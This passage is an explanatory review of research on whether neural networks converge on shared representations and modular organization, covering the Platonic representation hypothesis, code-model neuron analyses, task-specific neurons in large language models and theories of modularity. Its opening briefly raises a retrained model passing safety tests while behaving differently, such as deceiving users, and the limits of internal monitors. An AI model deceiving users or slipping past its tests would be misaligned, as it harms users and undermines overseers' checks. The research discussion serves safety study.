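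For safety testing, the BERT result is the more worrying one. A retrained model that passes the same tests as before may still behave differently in situations the tests leave out. Those experiments used a small model on a narrow task, and later language models have far more varied training data, which should make shortcuts like word overlap less successful. It would take repeated training runs of much larger models to find out whether the seed also affects, say, how readily a model deceives its users.

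### The size of the models compared

Nobody has published a comparison of frontier models that differ only in their random seed. Bali and colleagues trained models with up to 124 million weights, and van der Wal and colleagues up to 410 million, both partly because they lacked the computing power to go further. For the same reason, the experiment on artificial brackets used three seeds for its most important configuration and a single run for the others. Van der Wal and colleagues mention another team that trained ten models with 7 billion weights each, but that team did not release the intermediate versions needed to study how the models developed.

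The trends in small models don't settle what to expect from large ones. Predictions became more alike as the Pythia models grew, but middle-layer attention heads became less alike as Bali's models grew deeper. If both trends continue, two frontier models trained from different seeds would give very similar answers using quite different heads. Alternatively, weight decay, much longer training or larger size might make the heads converge. A developer could learn a lot by retraining a moderately large model two or three times, with its production settings, before relying on an internal monitor for its successors.

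## Models of different design and training data

A successor model usually differs from its predecessor in more than its random seed, since the developer may also have enlarged it, changed its design and collected new training data. A structure that reappears after all of these changes is convergent in a much stronger sense than one that reappears only across different seeds.

Such models also have different numbers of layers and neurons, which makes their parts harder to match. Many researchers therefore compare relations within each model, such as which inputs it treats as similar or which tasks depend on the same neurons.

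### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects. According to the hypothesis, photographs and sentences are like those shadows, and large enough models learn the same representation of the world from either.

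To compare an image model with a language model, the researchers used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that the image model represented most similarly. They did the same for its caption in the language model, then counted how many items were in both lists:

*score* = number of shared neighbors / 10, averaged over all the pictures

If a picture of a lighthouse and its caption share three of their ten neighbors, they score 0.3. Two unrelated models would share about 10/1,023 of their neighbors, or 0.01.

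Language models that predicted text better had higher scores with image models. The highest scores were only about 0.16, so even these models agreed on fewer than two neighbors in ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining disagreement is mostly noise or a real difference. They also compared 78 image models with one another and found that those that did well on a wide range of visual tasks were more alike than weaker ones.

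"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (Huh et al., 2024) suggests three reasons why different models come to represent data in similar ways. First, the more tasks a model must perform, the fewer representations work well for all of them. Second, a larger model is more likely to be able to express the best representation. Third, training tends to find simple solutions, which rules out many of the complicated ways a large model could fit the same data. All three imply that models should become more alike as they grow.

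The hypothesis also has a mathematical version. Some networks learn by judging whether two observations occurred close together. Under ideal conditions, the similarity that such a network assigns to *a* and *b* is, up to a constant,

*similarity*(*a*, *b*) = log(*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) · *P*(*b*)))

where *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that the two occur together. Suppose 10 percent of scenes contain snow, 2 percent contain skis and 1 percent contain both. Snow and skis then occur together 0.01/(0.10 × 0.02) = 5 times as often as they would by chance, so their similarity is log 5. If every scene had exactly one photograph and one description, and neither left anything out, a network trained on either would arrive at the same number.

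Real photographs and captions leave out a great deal. The researchers' example is the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is hard to express as a picture. They expect the information that two kinds of data share to limit how similar the models can become. Consistent with this, longer and more detailed captions raised the scores.

The idea may apply beyond pictures and text. Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* describes seven independently trained models of materials that differ in design and data but organize the chemical elements in the same periodic pattern. Chemistry is a favorable case, because any good model of materials would have to capture the strong regularity of the periodic table.

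### How much of the similarity is real

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some similarity scores rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common. One cause is width, the length of the list of numbers that represents each input. With long lists and few examples, the CKA score that researchers use to compare training runs is above zero even for unrelated data. The other cause is depth, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, so a high score by chance is more likely. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, while two with 40 layers each have 1,600.

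To correct for both, the team shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, repeated the whole analysis many times, and found the threshold τ that only about 5 percent of the shuffled scores exceeded. They then rescaled the real score *s*:

*calibrated score* = (*s* − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if *s* is below τ

If the real score is 0.46 and the threshold is 0.40, the calibrated score is 0.06/0.60, or 0.10. Calibration reduced CKA's correlation with the quality of the language model from 0.86 to 0.45. The nearest-neighbor score hardly changed, and its correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models increasingly agree on which things are neighbors, but not on how far apart things are.

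Even the agreement on neighbors depends on the number of pictures. A set of 1,024 pictures may contain only two cars, and both models will then match them. Among millions, an image model may match a car to another photographed from the same angle, while a language model matches its caption to one that mentions the same make. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million, and the score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of image models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so a larger collection does not by itself destroy agreement.

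When the team compared the nearest 1 percent of the collection, whatever its size, the score for images and text stayed about the same. The original test had also used about 1 percent, ten neighbors out of 1,024. Its result was therefore evidence of agreement on broad categories, which is much less than a shared representation of the world.

A further experiment used photographs in 1,000 categories, with captions of up to 500 words. Longer captions increased the agreement between image and language models only up to 100 to 250 words, so missing description explains only part of the gap. Measured by CKA, which mostly reflects the largest differences between inputs, agreement between image and language models was 83 to 92 percent of that between two image models. It was only 51 to 58 percent when measured by how similarly the models ranked all the distances between pictures. For distances within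 a single category, however, it was 77 to 85 percent, which doesn't fit a simple division into shared broad structure and unshared detail.

Researchers disagree about whether language models will keep becoming more like image models as they improve. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that the trend leveled off among recent ones when they ranked the models by reasoning and knowledge tests, but partly continued when they ranked them by how well they predict text. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that the trend continues for newer models if the image captions are clean and informative, but that image and language models remain far less alike than two models of the same kind.

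Noisy data could make this gap look larger than it is. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) treats a measured CKA score as the true alignment multiplied by the reliability of each kind of data. If the true alignment were 0.6 and the reliabilities of the pictures and captions were 0.8 and 0.7, the measured score would be 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.34. More reliable captions would then raise the score even if the models stayed the same.

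In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) argue that part of the gap is permanent. They found that no linear transformation, such as a rotation combined with stretching, could align existing image and language representations. They trace this to the data, so they expect it to persist however large the models become. Vision-language models made fewer mistakes on some simple tasks when their vision and language parts were better aligned, so the mismatch seems to matter in practice.

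Agreement is much stronger between language models, which is the most relevant comparison for a developer who replaces one language model with another. Koepke and colleagues compared how six language models ordered the captions within each category and found correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, even between models from different developers. The models had probably learned from much of the same web text, and captions of ordinary objects are an easy test. Still, the result fits the expectation that common content should carry over from one language model to the next.

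### Two models of computer code

Two models could represent the same inputs as similar and still compute those representations in different ways. *What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) compared the internal processing of two code-writing models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, on Python and Rust. Code suits this comparison because a programming language has a fixed list of constructions, such as loops and conditions. Wilam tested 58 in Python and 57 in Rust.

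For each construction, he wrote 50 prompts per context that used it in different ways, and recorded which neurons were active in all of them. A second set of prompts contained the construction's keyword in places where it had no grammatical role, such as a comment. Neurons active in the first set but not the second respond to the construction rather than the word. If 200 neurons are active in every prompt with a real "for" loop, and 150 of them are also active whenever "for" appears in a comment, the remaining 50 give the construction a concept fraction of 50/200, or 25 percent.

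The two models largely agreed on which constructions had high concept fractions. The rank correlation was 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust, where 1 means identical rankings. In both models, the average fraction was two to three times as high for Rust as for Python. Wilam attributes this to Rust's stricter syntax, and the difference was largest for Python constructions with the most ambiguous keywords.

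The models did this processing in different layers. The concept fraction peaked around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 in DeepSeek, and each model used similar layers for both languages. For six simple Python keywords, including "import" and "break", many neurons were already active in Qwen's second and third layers, but almost none were active in DeepSeek until layers 10 to 12, after which the number rose smoothly.

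Wilam concludes that content is universal but its computational organization is not. Both models can write Python, so both must represent all of these constructions in some form. The agreement between them was in how many neurons each construction has to itself, which is partly a matter of organization. The agreement may therefore extend a little further than Wilam suggests.

The difference in depth is less certain than it looks. Wilam used the same cutoff for both models, counting a neuron as active if its output was above 0.5 or below -0.5. If typical output size changes from layer to layer, and does so differently in each model, this cutoff will be stricter in some places than in others. Nearly every neuron in Qwen's late layers passed it. A cutoff adjusted to each layer would be a useful check.

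If the difference is real, it goes against the expectation that features appear at similar depths because complex ones have to follow simpler ones. That rule constrains only their order, and the same features can apparently appear early or late in a model. Attention heads kept roughly the same depth when researchers changed only the random seed, so the design or the training data may determine the depth.

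Qwen and DeepSeek differ in design, data, training procedure and seed, and Wilam says he cannot separate the effects of these differences. Two models are also too few to show how much models usually differ.

### Four kinds of task in six language models

In the human brain, some broad mental abilities depend on different networks of cortical areas. One network handles language. Another, the multiple-demand network, is active in mathematics, logic and reading computer code. A third is active when people reason about what others think and feel, and a fourth when they predict how physical objects will behave. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models have a similar division.

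The six models tested are openly available, have 24 billion to 123 billion weights, and come from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. They are roughly 60 to 300 times as large as the biggest models in the main seed comparisons. The 46 tasks covered language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each consisted of pairs of nearly identical prompts with different correct answers. For instance, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". In a social task, the model had to say how Ali feels after winning or losing a competition.

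To find the neurons that each task depends on, the researchers used attribution patching. The direct method would be to replace one neuron's activity with its activity on the other prompt, see how the answer changes, and repeat this for more than a million neurons. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects together:

*importance* = (activity on the original prompt − activity on the alternative) × gradient

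The gradient measures how strongly the model's preference for the right answer responds to a small increase in the neuron's activity. Suppose a neuron has an activity of 3 after "keys" and 1 after "key", and each unit of activity adds 0.2 to the preference for "are". Its importance is (3 − 1) × 0.2, or 0.4. A neuron that distinguishes the two words equally well but has no influence on the verb has an importance of zero. The estimate assumes that the effect is proportional to the change in activity, which is only roughly true.

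For each task, the researchers kept the most important 0.1 percent of neurons, which was between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They compared the sets for two tasks with the Jaccard index, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If two sets of 100 neurons share 20, they contain 180 different neurons, so the index is 20/180, or about 11 percent.

The average index was 12.9 percent for two tasks of the same kind and 3.0 percent for two tasks of different kinds. A program that sorted the tasks into four groups by their overlap alone came close to reproducing the four kinds, with an agreement of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is what chance would give.

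These percentages indicate only partial separation between the kinds of task. For sets of equal size, an index of 12.9 percent means that two tasks of the same kind share about 23 percent of their neurons, so most of their neurons differ. An index of 3.0 percent means that tasks of different kinds share about 6 percent. Two random sets of this size would have an index of only about 0.05 percent, so different kinds of task share far more neurons than independent modules would.

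### Switching the neurons off

Importance scores are estimates, so Han and colleagues also tested the neurons directly. While the model did one task, they replaced the activity of the neurons most important for another task with the activity those neurons would have had on the alternative prompt. This lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were of the same kind and 2.5 points when they were not.

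| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Overlap within the kind | Overlap with other kinds | Accuracy lost within the kind | Accuracy lost in other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

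The language neurons were the most specialized. The result for social reasoning was in the same direction but not statistically significant. Formal reasoning has so many tasks that it supplies about two-thirds of the same-kind pairs, so it weighs heavily in the overall average. If each kind counted equally, the average loss within a kind would be 19.1 points, still far more than the loss across kinds.

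The size of the losses depends on how the neurons are switched off. Replacing their activity with activity from the alternative prompt pushes the model toward the wrong answer, whereas replacing it with each neuron's average only removes information. When averages were used in a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, the loss was only 1.8 points on physical reasoning tasks, compared with 0.6 on other kinds of task. The difference was still significant, but the model could evidently do most physical tasks without these neurons.

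The separation also fades when the sets include less important neurons. When the sets contained the top 5 percent of neurons instead of the top 0.1 percent, sets for tasks of the same kind overlapped only 1.4 times as much as sets for tasks of different kinds. Part of this decline occurs because larger sets overlap more by chance. The rest suggests that a small number of neurons are specialized, while many others take part in several kinds of task.

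In one demonstration, a model answered a question about a rubber band left in a hot car. With the top 5 percent of its physical-reasoning neurons set to zero, its answer was grammatical but got the physics wrong. With its language neurons removed instead, the physics was sound but the grammar was faulty. Fluent output is therefore poor evidence that a model's reasoning is intact.

### Agreement between models, and GPT-2

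The pattern of overlap was similar in all six models. The researchers ranked the pairs of tasks by overlap in each model and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which averaged 0.70. Ignoring ties, this means that when one pair of tasks overlapped more than another in one model, it also did so in a second model about 85 percent of the time. The effects of switching neurons off were somewhat less consistent across models, with an average τ of 0.59.

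The specialized neurons for all four kinds of task were mostly in the middle and late layers, where neurons for different kinds of task lay side by side. Only the language neurons were also common in early layers. The brain's networks occupy separate patches of cortex, so the models resemble the brain in organization but not in placement.

The same analysis of the smallest version of GPT-2 served as a comparison. On the language tasks, the model answered both versions correctly 77 percent of the time, but on the three kinds of reasoning it did so only 3 to 9 percent of the time. It had a weak division between language and everything else, and hardly any division within reasoning. The prompts and the method therefore don't produce the four groups by themselves.

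Han and colleagues also take this to mean that the division depends on a model's ability to do the tasks. GPT-2 is a weak test of that idea. It usually gave the same answer to both versions of a reasoning problem, so attribution patching had no correct reasoning to trace. It is also at least 190 times smaller than the other models and was trained on different data. Comparing checkpoints of one large model, saved as it learned each kind of reasoning, would show more directly whether the division appears along with the ability.

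Similar wording could also explain the division, since social tasks mention people and physical tasks mention objects. A program that grouped the prompts by meaning scored 0.39, compared with 0.78 for grouping by neurons, so wording accounts for some of the division but probably not all of it. Seven of the nine physical tasks also share one template, and many of the formal tasks have numbers as answers. Because the researchers measured importance at the last word of the prompt, some of the shared neurons may help produce a type of answer rather than reason.

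### From six models to a general principle

Han and colleagues compare their result to wings, which evolved separately in bats and birds. If brains and language models develop the same division despite being created by very different processes, the division may be a general property of intelligent systems. They add that a brain saves energy by activating few neurons at a time, but training does not penalize a language model for activating neurons, so specialization would not depend on saving energy. They suggest instead that separate neurons keep different computations, and the learning of different skills, from interfering with one another.

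The analogy with wings requires independent origins, but the models are not fully independent of the brain because they learned from text written by people. If people use separate brain systems for mathematics and for thinking about others, their writing may keep the two subjects somewhat apart, for example in textbooks and novels, and a model could learn the division from that. The six models are also not very independent of each other. All are transformers trained largely on public web text, and two pairs come from the same developer.

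The researchers also chose the groups based on neuroscience. The program that sorted the tasks by overlap recovered the four groups, but only from tasks that the researchers had selected to represent them. Tasks that don't belong to a single group, such as estimating a price or planning a journey, might have produced different groups. The researchers also acknowledge that many of the tasks have never been tested in a brain scanner, so matching them to a human network is a well-founded guess.

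The study also included only one training run of each model, so a difference between two models could come from the seed, the design or the data. The similarities are easier to interpret because they held across changes in all three. It is therefore reasonable to call the broad division convergent across current large transformers trained on web text. It is unknown whether a model that is not a transformer, or one trained on something other than human writing, would also have this division.

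In Han and colleagues' summary, earlier studies gave less clear results. Hanna and colleagues (2026) compared tasks about the form of language, such as grammar, with tasks that use language to reason or recall facts, and found only a partial separation between them. AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) looked for specialized neurons with a method from brain imaging that selects neurons that respond more to one kind of material than to another. They found neurons that language tasks depended on, but their results for reasoning were mixed. A neuron's response to a kind of material doesn't show that it influences the answer, so the difference in method may explain some of the disagreement.

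### Faces and objects

Whether training should produce separate modules depends on the tasks, and recognizing faces and recognizing objects are the best-known example. *A tale of two lexica* describes an experiment in which Dobs and colleagues (2022) trained two image networks of the same design, one to recognize faces and the other to recognize objects. Each did worse than the other on the task it had not learned. Evidently, features that are good for telling people apart are not the best for recognizing objects.

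A network that has to do both tasks could compromise on one set of features or develop two. Han and colleagues report that a single network trained on both divided into two largely separate parts without being instructed to. This result gives a computational reason for a separate face area, while the map of visual space may explain the area's location.

The network in that experiment was trained explicitly to recognize faces. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* used a network that learned only to tell one image from another, with no category labels. It still developed units selective for faces and others selective for scenes, and removing each group impaired recognition in a different way. Specialization can therefore come from the images themselves, and the weak face channels in the network trained without faces suggest how much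 having faces in the training images contributes.

### When networks form modules

Researchers have proposed several theories to predict more exactly when modules form. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) considers networks whose neurons cannot have negative activity and whose training penalizes high activity, much as the brain has to save energy. Whether such a network forms separate modules for two features depends most on whether the data contain extreme values of both features in every combination.

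Suppose two uncorrelated features each vary between −1 and 1 around an average of zero. A neuron that represents one of them needs a constant of 1 added to its input to keep its activity from going below zero. Adding a constant uses energy equal to its square, so two separate neurons use 1² + 1² = 2. A single neuron that adds the features together needs a constant large enough to offset their lowest sum. If both features can be −1 at the same time, that constant is 2, and the mixed neuron uses 2² = 4, more than the separate neurons. If that combination never occurs and the lowest sum is −1, the mixed neuron uses only 1² = 1, less than the separate neurons.

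The theory gives exact conditions for simple linear networks, and experiments on more complex networks showed the same trend. Removing the extreme combinations from the data made neurons respond to a mixture of features. Removing combinations from the middle, or making the features correlated while keeping the extremes, had less effect.

Text may well meet this condition for different kinds of reasoning. A detective novel requires both logic and an understanding of people, a proof requires only logic, a love letter requires only an understanding of people, and a list of street names requires neither. This could help explain the division in language models, but it is an extrapolation, because their training typically penalizes large weights rather than activity.

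In *When and why modular representations emerge*, Johnston and Fusi (2026) found that networks formed groups of specialized neurons for complex behavior, such as following different rules in different contexts, only when their input varied in a few independent ways. They also describe modules that are separate directions in the activity of a whole population of neurons. Comparing individual neurons would miss these modules, so a language model could be more modular than its neurons suggest.

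Having few neurons or connections can encourage a network to specialize, since it leaves less room for duplicated work. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* reports that separate wiring alone seldom makes the parts of a network specialize, and that specialization requires an environment with meaningfully separable features. The implications for larger language models are unclear, since they have more neurons but also learn more things.

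Noise may also cause networks to become modular. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (Qian, Liang and Fiete, 2025) trained small networks to compute four unrelated functions of four separate inputs. A modular network would have four channels that never mix. Ordinary training did not produce this solution, because far more solutions mix the inputs and unmix them later. Adding random noise of a constant size didn't help. When the noise grew with a neuron's activity, as it does in real neurons, four separate channels formed.

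The reason lies in how noise adds to the network's error. For a network with one hidden layer, the average extra error is proportional to

Σ *w*² · |*h*|^α

where *h* is a neuron's activity, *w* is the weight of one of its outgoing connections, and α says how quickly the noise grows with activity. For noise of constant size, α is zero and only the weights count, so the network pays nothing extra for mixing its channels. When α is 1 or 2, strong activity combined with strong connections becomes costly. The network can reduce this cost with neurons that respond only to what their own channel needs. In linear networks, even this kind of noise produced no modules.

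With too much noise, the networks became more modular but less accurate. The number of training examples they needed also grew exponentially with the number of separate functions. Qian, Liang and Fiete point out that brains often form modules early in development, guided by processes that evolved over a very long time. An animal could hardly collect enough experience to discover all its modules by itself, which is one reason it helps to specify broad regions before the senses begin to work.

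Qian, Liang and Fiete found that ordinary training tends to mix everything, while Han's team found a division in large language models. The apparent contradiction may come from how the two studies define modules. Qian, Liang and Fiete looked for channels with no connections between them, while Han's team looked for neurons that matter more for some tasks than for others, which can exist even in a network where everything is connected. Researchers could test the stricter definition in language models by measuring whether the neurons for physical reasoning receive most of their input from one another or from the same earlier neurons as the rest of the model.
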